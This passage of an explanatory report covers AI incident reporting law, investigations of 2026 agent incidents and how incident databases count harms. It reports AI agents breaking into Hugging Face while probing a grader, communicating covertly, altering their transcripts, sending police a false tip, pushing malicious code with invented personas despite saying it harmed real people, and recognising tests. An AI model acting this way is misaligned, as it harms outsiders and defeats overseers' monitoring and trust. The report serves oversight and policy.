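Preserving evidence is part of the response stage, as is shutting the agent down. A developer that wiped the test machines before saving the evidence could stop the agent but lose the only record of why it made the payment. The agencies advise organisations to apply the practices throughout an incident, so the list should not be read as a strict sequence. The three steps that involve outsiders come last, after recovery, and a developer that followed the list in order would warn the victim only after repairing its own systems, which would often be too late.

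The agencies advise organisations to prepare by rehearsing reporting as well as containment, working with independent auditors, and setting up channels for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel costs little and would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

The practices also call for organisations to set criteria for grading incidents by severity. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each organisation has to devise its own. Two developers could grade the same event differently, and one might notify the government while the other did not. Neither would face a penalty, because the practices are voluntary.

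On 14 May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, including many of the people who would have to do this work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621), published in November 2026, summarises the findings, which cover attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The hospital chatbot's error would fall within this scope.

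The report identifies gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to AI incidents. Future work includes updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyberattacks, helping model developers prepare for incidents, and improving how organisations monitor systems, collect evidence and share what they learn. NIST also wants to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. This matters for reporting because, when a hospital chatbot makes an error, one company may have trained the underlying model, another may have built the chatbot, and the hospital chose to use it. Without a rule on who must report the error, each can assume that one of the others will.

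### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require developers under federal law to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. As in Illinois, the time would run from when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. Developers would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

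The bill has the same four triggers as the state laws, but drops the requirement of an injury from two of them:

| Trigger | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights | Only if it causes death or injury | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Always |
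| Deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |

This small change in wording would make a large difference. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, would probably be reportable. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but agents that leave a sealed environment and attack another company fit any ordinary meaning of the phrase. An incident report must also state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, so the duty to report isn't limited to models the public can use.

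Wider reporting triggers will bring in some trivial cases. An engineer who opens a file of model weights with the wrong permissions has arguably gained unauthorised access, and the bill makes no exception for harmless mistakes. But only a few companies train frontier models, so the Under Secretary's staff could probably handle these reports much more easily than the FDA handles the millions it receives.

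The bill requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and whether internal use was involved. It doesn't require the developer to explain the cause or the correction. The Under Secretary can require more by regulation, but without such a regulation, a federal report could contain less than a California report, which must include a plain description.

The penalties are heavier than California's. A developer could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue to enforce the duty. A suit by the US attorney general would take priority over theirs.

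The other requirements depend on a company's size. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, explains the three tiers:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report incidents and publish information about its models.
- A company that also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must publish a safety framework, register, and hire an independent auditor every year.
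- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a licensed organisation to assess it continually. The commentary puts roughly five companies in this group.

Licensed assessors could make the reporting duty more effective. They would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would have to report at least every six months. They would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give assessors a reason to record bad news, even though developers hire them.

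Assessors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable way to measure either, so two competent assessors could easily disagree about the same model.

The bill also provides for emergency orders, which go well beyond collecting information. Officials might first learn from an incident report that an order is needed. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" simply as a present or impending catastrophic risk. If officials could issue an order only for such a risk, a company could dispute whether one escaped agent met the definition, and the dispute might not be settled until after the emergency.

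Coverage could shrink over time. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend the law to them.

### The seven-day alternative and the state of both bills

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would set a seven-day deadline. That would give engineers more time to establish what happened, but other companies could be attacked by the same method in the meantime. In the Hugging Face case, a seven-day deadline counted from the announcement on 16 July would have fallen on 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public. Congress could combine the two bills' deadlines by requiring a short notice within 72 hours and a fuller account after seven days, much as the EU does for cyberattacks.

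Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, though members can reintroduce them. The Express Tribune has reported that Democrats plan a "flood" of AI bills when they take control of Congress. A new bill could keep the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules and drop its most disputed provision, the override of state law.

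### Should a federal law override the states?

A single national rule would spare developers from reporting the same event to several governments. From January 2027, a developer may have to notify three states, with two different deadlines. This duplication isn't a very strong argument for overriding state laws, because the three states use the same definition of an incident, their forms are short, and the companies that must complete them are among the richest in the world. The burden would grow if many more states passed laws with different definitions.

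A better argument for a single federal office is that it could compare reports from every developer, consult the intelligence agencies and warn the whole country. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record will make AI harms easier to deal with, and three state offices with confidential files can't easily provide one. The FRONTIER Act would also cover thefts and escapes that the states currently miss, so overriding state law would not necessarily weaken reporting.

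But Congress could get most of these benefits without overriding the states. It could require every developer to report to a federal office and let states accept a copy of the report. Federal health privacy law works roughly this way, setting a minimum standard while allowing states to give patients stronger protection. Companies would still have to comply with stricter state rules but would no longer need to write separate accounts of each incident.

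The main danger of overriding state law is a gap in reporting. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a way to receive reports. If state reporting duties ended when the president signed the bill, developers could have no office to report to for six months. The gap could last longer if the Under Secretary missed the deadline, as CISA did with its rule on reporting cyberattacks.

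States have also been quicker to experiment. California's law came first, New York shortened the deadline, and Illinois added independent audits. A federal override would make such improvements depend on Congress, which may take years to correct a bad definition. The public would also depend on one federal office, whose leaders might lose interest or prefer not to embarrass the industry. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by giving state attorneys general access to reports and a right to sue. But they could enforce only the federal rules, and would have to stand aside if the US attorney general brought the same case.

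On balance, the case for a national reporting duty is much stronger than the case for abolishing the state duties now. If Congress wants a single rule, it could keep the state duties in force until the federal office has received and reviewed reports for a year or two. By then California should have published its first summaries, and Congress could compare the incidents reported under the two systems.

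## How AI incidents are detected and investigated

Reporting deadlines start only after somebody notices the incident. In the best-documented cases of 2026, detection took between a few days and about seven months, and the developer wasn't always the first to know.

### Who notices first

AI companies monitor their systems in layers. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. People still catch much of what this monitoring misses. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure excludes any failures that neither people nor monitors detected.

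If a failure does a little harm to many people, the company may have no way of seeing it, and detection depends on the people affected. They might report a bug, go to the police or talk to a journalist. The main incidents of 2026 happened during tests, with no customers to complain, and came to light in other ways:

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July |
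| Agents in a UK AISI test targeted real people and organisations | 25–28 July | UK AISI's security team, on 28 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | Anthropic, in late September |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to another organisation's system | January | Anthropic, in August |

UK AISI discovered the incident when its general network security monitoring, which was not designed to watch the test, flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour, but agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. Outside the institute, the maintainer of an open-source project refused to accept an agent's malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in a sealed environment.

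Anthropic had to search old records, and by the end of July it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts (step-by-step records of test runs) and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an AI agent did the searching and missed a group of transcripts. Staff found that group, which contained the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR, the independent evaluator. Preparing the records for someone else exposed the gap, which is a good argument for outside review even when nobody doubts a company's honesty.

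Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) that contained signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Staff also have to recognise when something odd is serious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the attack. A monitor that can act immediately depends less on someone's judgement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, which can turn an incident into a near miss.

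Monitors that read a model's reasoning can miss an incident if they accept the model's mistaken justification for its actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI's study of its July incident, notes that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged one of the company's own incidents. The model had wrongly reasoned that its actions were acceptable, and the monitor would probably have accepted that reasoning.

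### Three dates for one false tip

Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police department said the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

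Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took between nine and eleven weeks to detect the tip and at most three more to notify the police. Even a law that covered the tip and required notification within 72 hours of discovery would not have shortened the time before detection.

In other cases, the delay seems to have come after discovery. For example, OpenAI waited a month to report the Medicare breach. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

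An incident report should give the dates when the incident occurred, was detected and was reported. California requires only the date of the incident. From that alone, an official can't tell whether a company monitors its models badly and needs to improve, or knew about a failure and kept quiet, which may call for a penalty.

Slow detection also lets a failure recur. In another Anthropic test, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It did this once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department hadn't processed any of the applications when the problem was discovered. Anthropic could probably have prevented the August submissions if someone had noticed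 the one in May.

### The evidence an investigator needs

Investigators have to establish what the system did, why it did it, and why nobody stopped it. The 2026 cases show what each kind of record can contribute:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | What the agent did, and in what order | An agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged its code |
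| Model version and settings | Which safeguards were on, and who else uses the same version | UK AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks |
| Instructions and permissions | Whether the agent broke a rule or found a gap in the rules | Anthropic had forbidden purchases and new accounts, but not submitting forms |
| Written reasoning | How the model justified its actions | Mythos 5 wrote that the real people it was targeting were simulated |
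| Company decisions | Why the conditions for the failure existed | UK AISI had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved |

An investigator with only the log of the police tip would see a model lying to the police, but would miss a second failure in the model's instructions. The people who wrote them told the model not to submit anything "destructive" but left it to judge what that meant.

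Records of company decisions are probably the hardest to get. Sidhu and colleagues include among these records documented safeguards, changes made after release, and procedures for approving work or raising an alarm. They can show whether somebody knowingly accepted the risk, so companies have an obvious reason to keep them from a claimant's lawyers.

Logs are useful only if the agent can't change them. The voluntary federal practices include keeping tamper-resistant logs, and the Hugging Face case shows why. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had made the record differ from what they had done. These were small trials, and METR did not see agents alter the underlying source of the transcripts. A more successful attempt could have misled investigators about what happened.

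Detailed logs also threaten privacy. A full log of the hospital chatbot's conversations would include children's weights, illnesses and medicines, and Sidhu and colleagues caution that removing names may not be enough to protect people. The hospital could keep the full log for a limited time under restricted access, and keep it longer if someone reports an incident. When several agents work together, their memory systems may not record enough to show which agent started a chain of events.

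### Three investigations compared

In the second half of 2026, three groups published detailed investigations of AI agents that had exceeded their limits:

| | Hugging Face break-in | UK AISI's test incident | Anthropic's unintended actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who led it** | METR, with a researcher from Redwood Research | UK AISI, with a separate assessment by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| **Access** | About 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, but not the main model | Transcripts with full reasoning, and the models | Presumably all of the company's own records |
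| **Main finding** | About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test was graded | Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked, it said this would harm real people | Four kinds of unintended action, with minimal effects |
| **Left open** | How training led to the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate | What in the training went wrong, and whether newer models behave better or only recognise tests | Whether outsiders would judge the cases the same way |

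### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI invited METR to investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan allowed two days, but after the team raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI let it return twice. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

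OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to cheat. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained their answers, and the attack on Hugging Face resulted from their efforts to learn how the grader worked. Some agents accepted a higher risk of failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the others.

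METR found that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the grader. This makes it harder to argue that they deceived OpenAI in the sense of California's law. It also suggests a fairly ordinary first correction, removing impossible tasks from the tests.

The agreement with OpenAI limited METR to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, notes that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. Their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems also continued after 13 July. METR could not examine either of these, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. It also could not question the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

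OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report points out. METR stands by those conclusions, but it acknowledges that knowing a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. Better access alone wouldn't solve this problem.

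The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, readers pointed out that METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One AI reviewer failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive, though METR found no sign that this was deliberate. A second review using a different developer's model would be a sensible check in future.

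OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify its claims. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the agents' reasoning, so readers who want to judge the agents' motives themselves have to rely on METR's.

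### UK AISI and the limits of a replay

UK AISI's incident came from 122 runs of a cybersecurity test across seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of a closed environment.

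UK AISI admitted several mistakes. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. Some agents with the correct instructions behaved the same way, so the faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour.

To learn more, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident. Air accident investigators can't crash the same aircraft again with one detail changed, but AI investigators can restart a model from a chosen point as often as they like. The replay had four steps:

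1. The investigators summarised what Mythos 5 had done up to the moment before it submitted the malicious code.
2. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let the model continue, while another AI system with no internet access simulated the replies from the outside world.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the test permitted it.

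With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5, when asked, usually said that an attack would do harm and was off limits. With 16 pieces, it still carried on with the attack in every trial. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%). Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

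This result is valuable because nobody could have learned it from the original log. In the log, Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, which looks like an honest mistake. The replays suggest that correcting the mistake would not have been enough. They are also evidence against the simple safety check of asking a model whether a plan is acceptable and trusting it to act on its answer.

A replay can still fail to reproduce an event, partly because a model may respond differently each time, even from the same starting point. The worst attack happened in one of Mythos 5's 43 runs. If one in 43 is the true rate, another 43 runs from the beginning would have a 36% chance of not producing it. UK AISI avoided much of this problem by starting its replays just before the attack, but those replays can't show how often a model would get that far.

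The original runs don't give a reliable rate either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs, or 21%. However, UK AISI found that one agent had left behind public messages and reusable accounts that later agents used, so the runs were not independent.

The replay also differed from the original incident because the model worked from a summary instead of its full history, and an AI system stood in for the maintainer and the internet. A model might notice that it is in a simulation. UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised simulations too often for the results to be trustworthy. If the developer has blocked outside access to the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, outsiders can't run a replay.

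Models' ability to recognise tests also makes it hard to tell whether they are improving. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in the replays, but UK AISI found that it more often reasoned that its conduct might be being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the change. If awareness explains it, the improvement might disappear outside tests.

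The two organisations discussed their findings as they worked. A few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group read versions without sensitive information. UK AISI has also agreed to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review. UK AISI could not determine what in Mythos 5's training had led to the gap between its words and its actions, because that would require detailed knowledge of how Anthropic trained it.

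### Anthropic's review of its own models

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers the visa forms, the police tip and other events. It sorts them into four groups:

- running commands on someone else's server through a basic software flaw,
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites,
- getting around restrictions on data that required payment or an access code, and
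- getting around limits on the model's own tool for retrieving web pages.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four break-ins it reported earlier, and says the ones it has found had minimal effects. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

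Readers mostly have to take Anthropic's word about how much harm its models did, though a company that wanted only to protect its reputation would hardly have volunteered most of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case for the same reason. The police tip is an exception, because the police gave their own account. They agreed that the tip had not led to an investigation, but were far more critical of the delay than Anthropic was. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

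### Who should investigate

A developer can start investigating an incident immediately, knows its own systems and can trace a failure back to training. Nobody else is likely to investigate the many small incidents. But a developer also decides which questions to ask and how much to publish, and it may have to defend itself in court over the same facts. Its investigation is most credible when someone else holds part of the evidence, as Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police did.

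An outside evaluator adds independence, but only as much as the company's terms allow. METR showed at least some independence from OpenAI when it published the agents' reasoning, described the limits of its access and reported findings that embarrassed the company. One LessWrong reader argued that METR's continued access depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, and that nobody should call the result independent. That conclusion goes too far, but the reader is right that METR has an incentive to keep OpenAI happy. The incentive would be stronger for an evaluator that also depended on fees from the companies it investigated.

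A testing body that investigates its own incident has full access to its staff and records, but it also has a reputation to protect. UK AISI handled this well by publishing its mistakes within about a week and involving both Anthropic and METR. Another institute might be less open, particularly if its budget were under review.

No country is known to have an independent public board for AI accidents, comparable to the NTSB in aviation. Such a board could compel evidence from every company, choose its own questions and notice patterns across developers. Faulty tests contributed to most of the incidents described here. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, UK AISI's had a misleading prompt, and Anthropic's practice visa form did not load. Before the four break-ins by its models, Anthropic had also wrongly told them that they had no internet access. Each organisation investigated its own fault,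 but a board could warn everyone who runs such tests that a broken task can lead a capable agent to act in the real world.

Proposals for investigating AI incidents still lack detail. METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training and the conditions of use led to the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers lead or at least review these investigations, which could happen under voluntary agreements. A LessWrong reader who criticised METR's access wanted a law giving neutral investigators access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board whenever an incident passes a set level of severity.

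The stronger proposal is better for the worst incidents, because a company could otherwise refuse access when outsiders need it most. A board would still depend on the developer's engineers to explain the system, as the NTSB depends on aircraft manufacturers, but it should reach its final conclusions without them. It should also be separate from any government body that tests models, or it might have to investigate its own colleagues.

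An investigation board would need some control over the model as well as the paperwork. Aviation law requires operators to preserve the wreckage, but OpenAI could decide for itself to lock away the model that led the Hugging Face attack. There were good safety reasons to take that model out of use, but a board could still require the company to keep an intact copy for investigators to run in a sealed environment under supervision.

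## Databases of AI incidents and how they classify and count

An investigation explains one incident, but finding out whether similar failures keep happening elsewhere requires comparable records of many incidents. The main public records of AI incidents come from news reports, and databases differ in how those reports are turned into entries.

### From a news story to an entry

Anyone can send a news story to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a web form. An editor reviews it and either attaches it to an existing incident or gives it a new incident number. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident, according to *From Incidents to Insights*. A handful of people, mostly current or former editors, had submitted hundreds of reports each.

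The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so an entry may rest on an unproven accusation. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AIID has separate categories for "variants", which resemble an earlier incident in their causes and harms, and "issues", which are harms that haven't happened yet.

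The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes five steps:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. Language models sort the groups related to AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label decides how the group counts.
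4. A model writes a title, a summary and other details from three of the articles.
5. A model compares the event with the ten most similar entries and merges it with any that match.

The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days. It is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event, so one long-running story can produce several entries.

In early October 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards. One deepfake video of an Indian actress appeared twice, and three entries covered overlapping cyberattacks on South Korean financial companies. The monitor also counted a speech by the head of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, as a hazard because he warned that AI could become "super dangerous".

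The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository accepts public submissions, as the AIID does. It covers events that become public and cause or could cause harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label AIID incidents. The tracker has no incidents of its own, so adding its total to the AIID's would count the same events twice.

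| Database | Who or what selects the entries | What one entry represents | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Editors | An alleged harm or near harm, with one or more reports | Numbering has passed 1,780 |
| OECD monitor | Language models | A group of news articles about an incident or hazard | About 18,100 in October 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Editors | A public event that caused or could cause harm | 2,872 distinct incidents together with the AIID |
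| MIT tracker | Takes its entries from the AIID | An AIID incident with extra labels | 1,600 |

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the combined figure for the AIID and AIAAIC. It merged those two databases with the OECD monitor in September 2026, when the monitor had about 17,000 entries. Removing the hazards, the duplicates and the incidents already covered by the other two databases left only 6,129. The monitor's total is therefore a poor guide to how many separate harms it has recorded.

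### What a useful record contains

The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a common form for AI incident reports. The form has 29 fields, reduced from 88 possible fields, and seven of them are mandatory.

One of the AIID's earliest entries shows how the form might work. In December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. The AIID's summary and two press reports, which Russo and colleagues reproduce, contain enough to fill in the seven mandatory fields (the first seven rows) and one optional one:

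| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Warehouse robot punctures can of bear repellent |
| Description | The spray escaped inside the building and workers needed treatment |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause or contributing factor |
| Submitter | Someone outside the company who read the press reports |
| Supporting material | Two press reports |
| Severity | Serious incident |
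| Type of harm | Physical |
| Amount of harm (optional) | 54 people treated, 24 of them in hospital and one in critical condition |
| System name and version (optional) | Unknown |
| Steps to reproduce the incident (optional) | Unknown |

This record describes the injuries well but doesn't explain why the robot hit the can. The manager of another warehouse could learn to keep bear repellent away from robots, but an engineer couldn't tell whether the robot's software needed fixing.

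The date, the country, the developer and the system's version are optional in Perset and colleagues' form, so someone could complete every mandatory field without identifying the product that failed. Authorities can make more fields mandatory, and any government that adopts the form should probably start with those four.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposes that mandatory reports cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues note that CSET would also ask for technical documents about the model, how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can repair it. The people filing reports often won't know all this at first, which is one reason CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate.

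### Classifying by cause and by harm

If the hospital chatbot injures a child, one analyst might file the case by cause, under "confused units", and another by harm, under "physical injury". Filing by cause would group it with a farming chatbot that recommends too much pesticide because of the same confusion, which would help engineers because they could fix both in the same way. Filing by harm would group it with a surgical robot that cuts a patient, which is more useful to a health regulator deciding where to send inspectors.

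The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts schemes for classifying both the causes of incidents and the harms. Goals, Methods, and Failures records what a system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". CSET's scheme classifies harms, and separates observable injury or loss from less tangible harm. MIT also has two schemes. Its causal scheme records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. The other sorts risks into seven areas with 24 subdivisions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AIID has not applied any scheme to all its incidents.

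News reports usually give much more detail about the harm than about its cause. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has tried to address this by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had such a response by March 2025.

Researchers increasingly use language models to classify incidents because people can't classify thousands of them quickly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how well this works. Two experts classified ten incidents separately and then agreed on an answer for each. The researchers compared eight models' classifications with those answers.

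The experts' agreement with each other on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several models agreed with the final answers at least that well. But when asked to assign the EU AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers then rewrote the instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five sets of labels. Because the researchers had used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions, the model would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

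Allmendinger and colleagues found much higher agreement, with a score of 0.92, between Claude Opus 5.5 and a human on 100 incidents. Their labels included the type of risk, who was harmed and which organisation provided the system, all of which are easier to judge than severity. Language models therefore seem good enough to sort incidents by type, but trends in average severity are much less reliable because even experts disagree on the scores.

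### One failure or a million

Suppose a fault in a hospital chatbot causes 1,000 children in 50 hospitals to get the wrong dose of a drug. An engineer might count one incident, a hospital regulator 50 and a doctor 1,000. All three would be right, but a database that mixed their methods would produce a meaningless total.

Entries in the AIID vary widely in size. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists one entry for reports that the messaging service Discord had wrongly banned more than 8,000 users, and at least nine for AI errors in court documents. Both choices are reasonable, since one company's system issued all the bans, while different lawyers and courts were responsible for the documents. But someone who only counted entries would conclude that the court errors were the larger problem.

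*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which it estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 combined many people's experiences, and one of those three drew on figures OpenAI had released about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of cases at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase measures how much more dangerous chatbots became.

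A database could avoid much of this confusion by recording, for each failure, how many systems had the fault, how many times it occurred and how many people it harmed. The OECD form already has an optional field for the number of people affected.

### What the press leaves out

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, about half of the AIID's incidents involve intentional harm, and only 2% happened before release. Systems that generate images, video or voices account for about half of the reports. The share involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the MIT tracker's language model attributed a falling share to systems lacking ability or robustness. This fall doesn't show that AI systems became more reliable, because an increase in deepfake scams would reduce every other category's share.

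These patterns partly reflect what journalists can see. A fake video of a politician is public from the start, but a test that goes wrong inside a company may stay secret. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to company filings and found that the organisations responsible had reported fewer than 2% of them. Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed to investors, either before the incident or in its next regular filing.

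Journalists also prefer sudden events to slow ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that gradual harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. None of the records included a child's own account, and most of the sources were in English.

One editor can also raise the count by searching harder in one place. The AIID added 109 incident numbers from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. At least 15 of the 148 concerned Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to work backwards through its local press. That search could explain more than a third of the increase. It made the database more complete, but it doesn't show that AI became more dangerous in Kosovo.

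Near misses are mostly absent from the AIID, even though it accepts them. When a nurse notices a wrong dose and calls the pharmacist, there is usually no news story. The AIID can therefore collect thousands of accounts of harm while missing most of the earlier, less harmful warnings.

### What a rising count can show

The AIID recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University figures cited by Globaia, a website that publishes its own selection of AI incidents. Three things determine such a count:

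recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

In this invented example, a count of 100 doubles for four different reasons:

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| People use AI more | 200 million | 10 | 10% | 200 |
| AI becomes more dangerous | 100 million | 20 | 10% | 200 |
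| The press pays more attention | 100 million | 10 | 20% | 200 |
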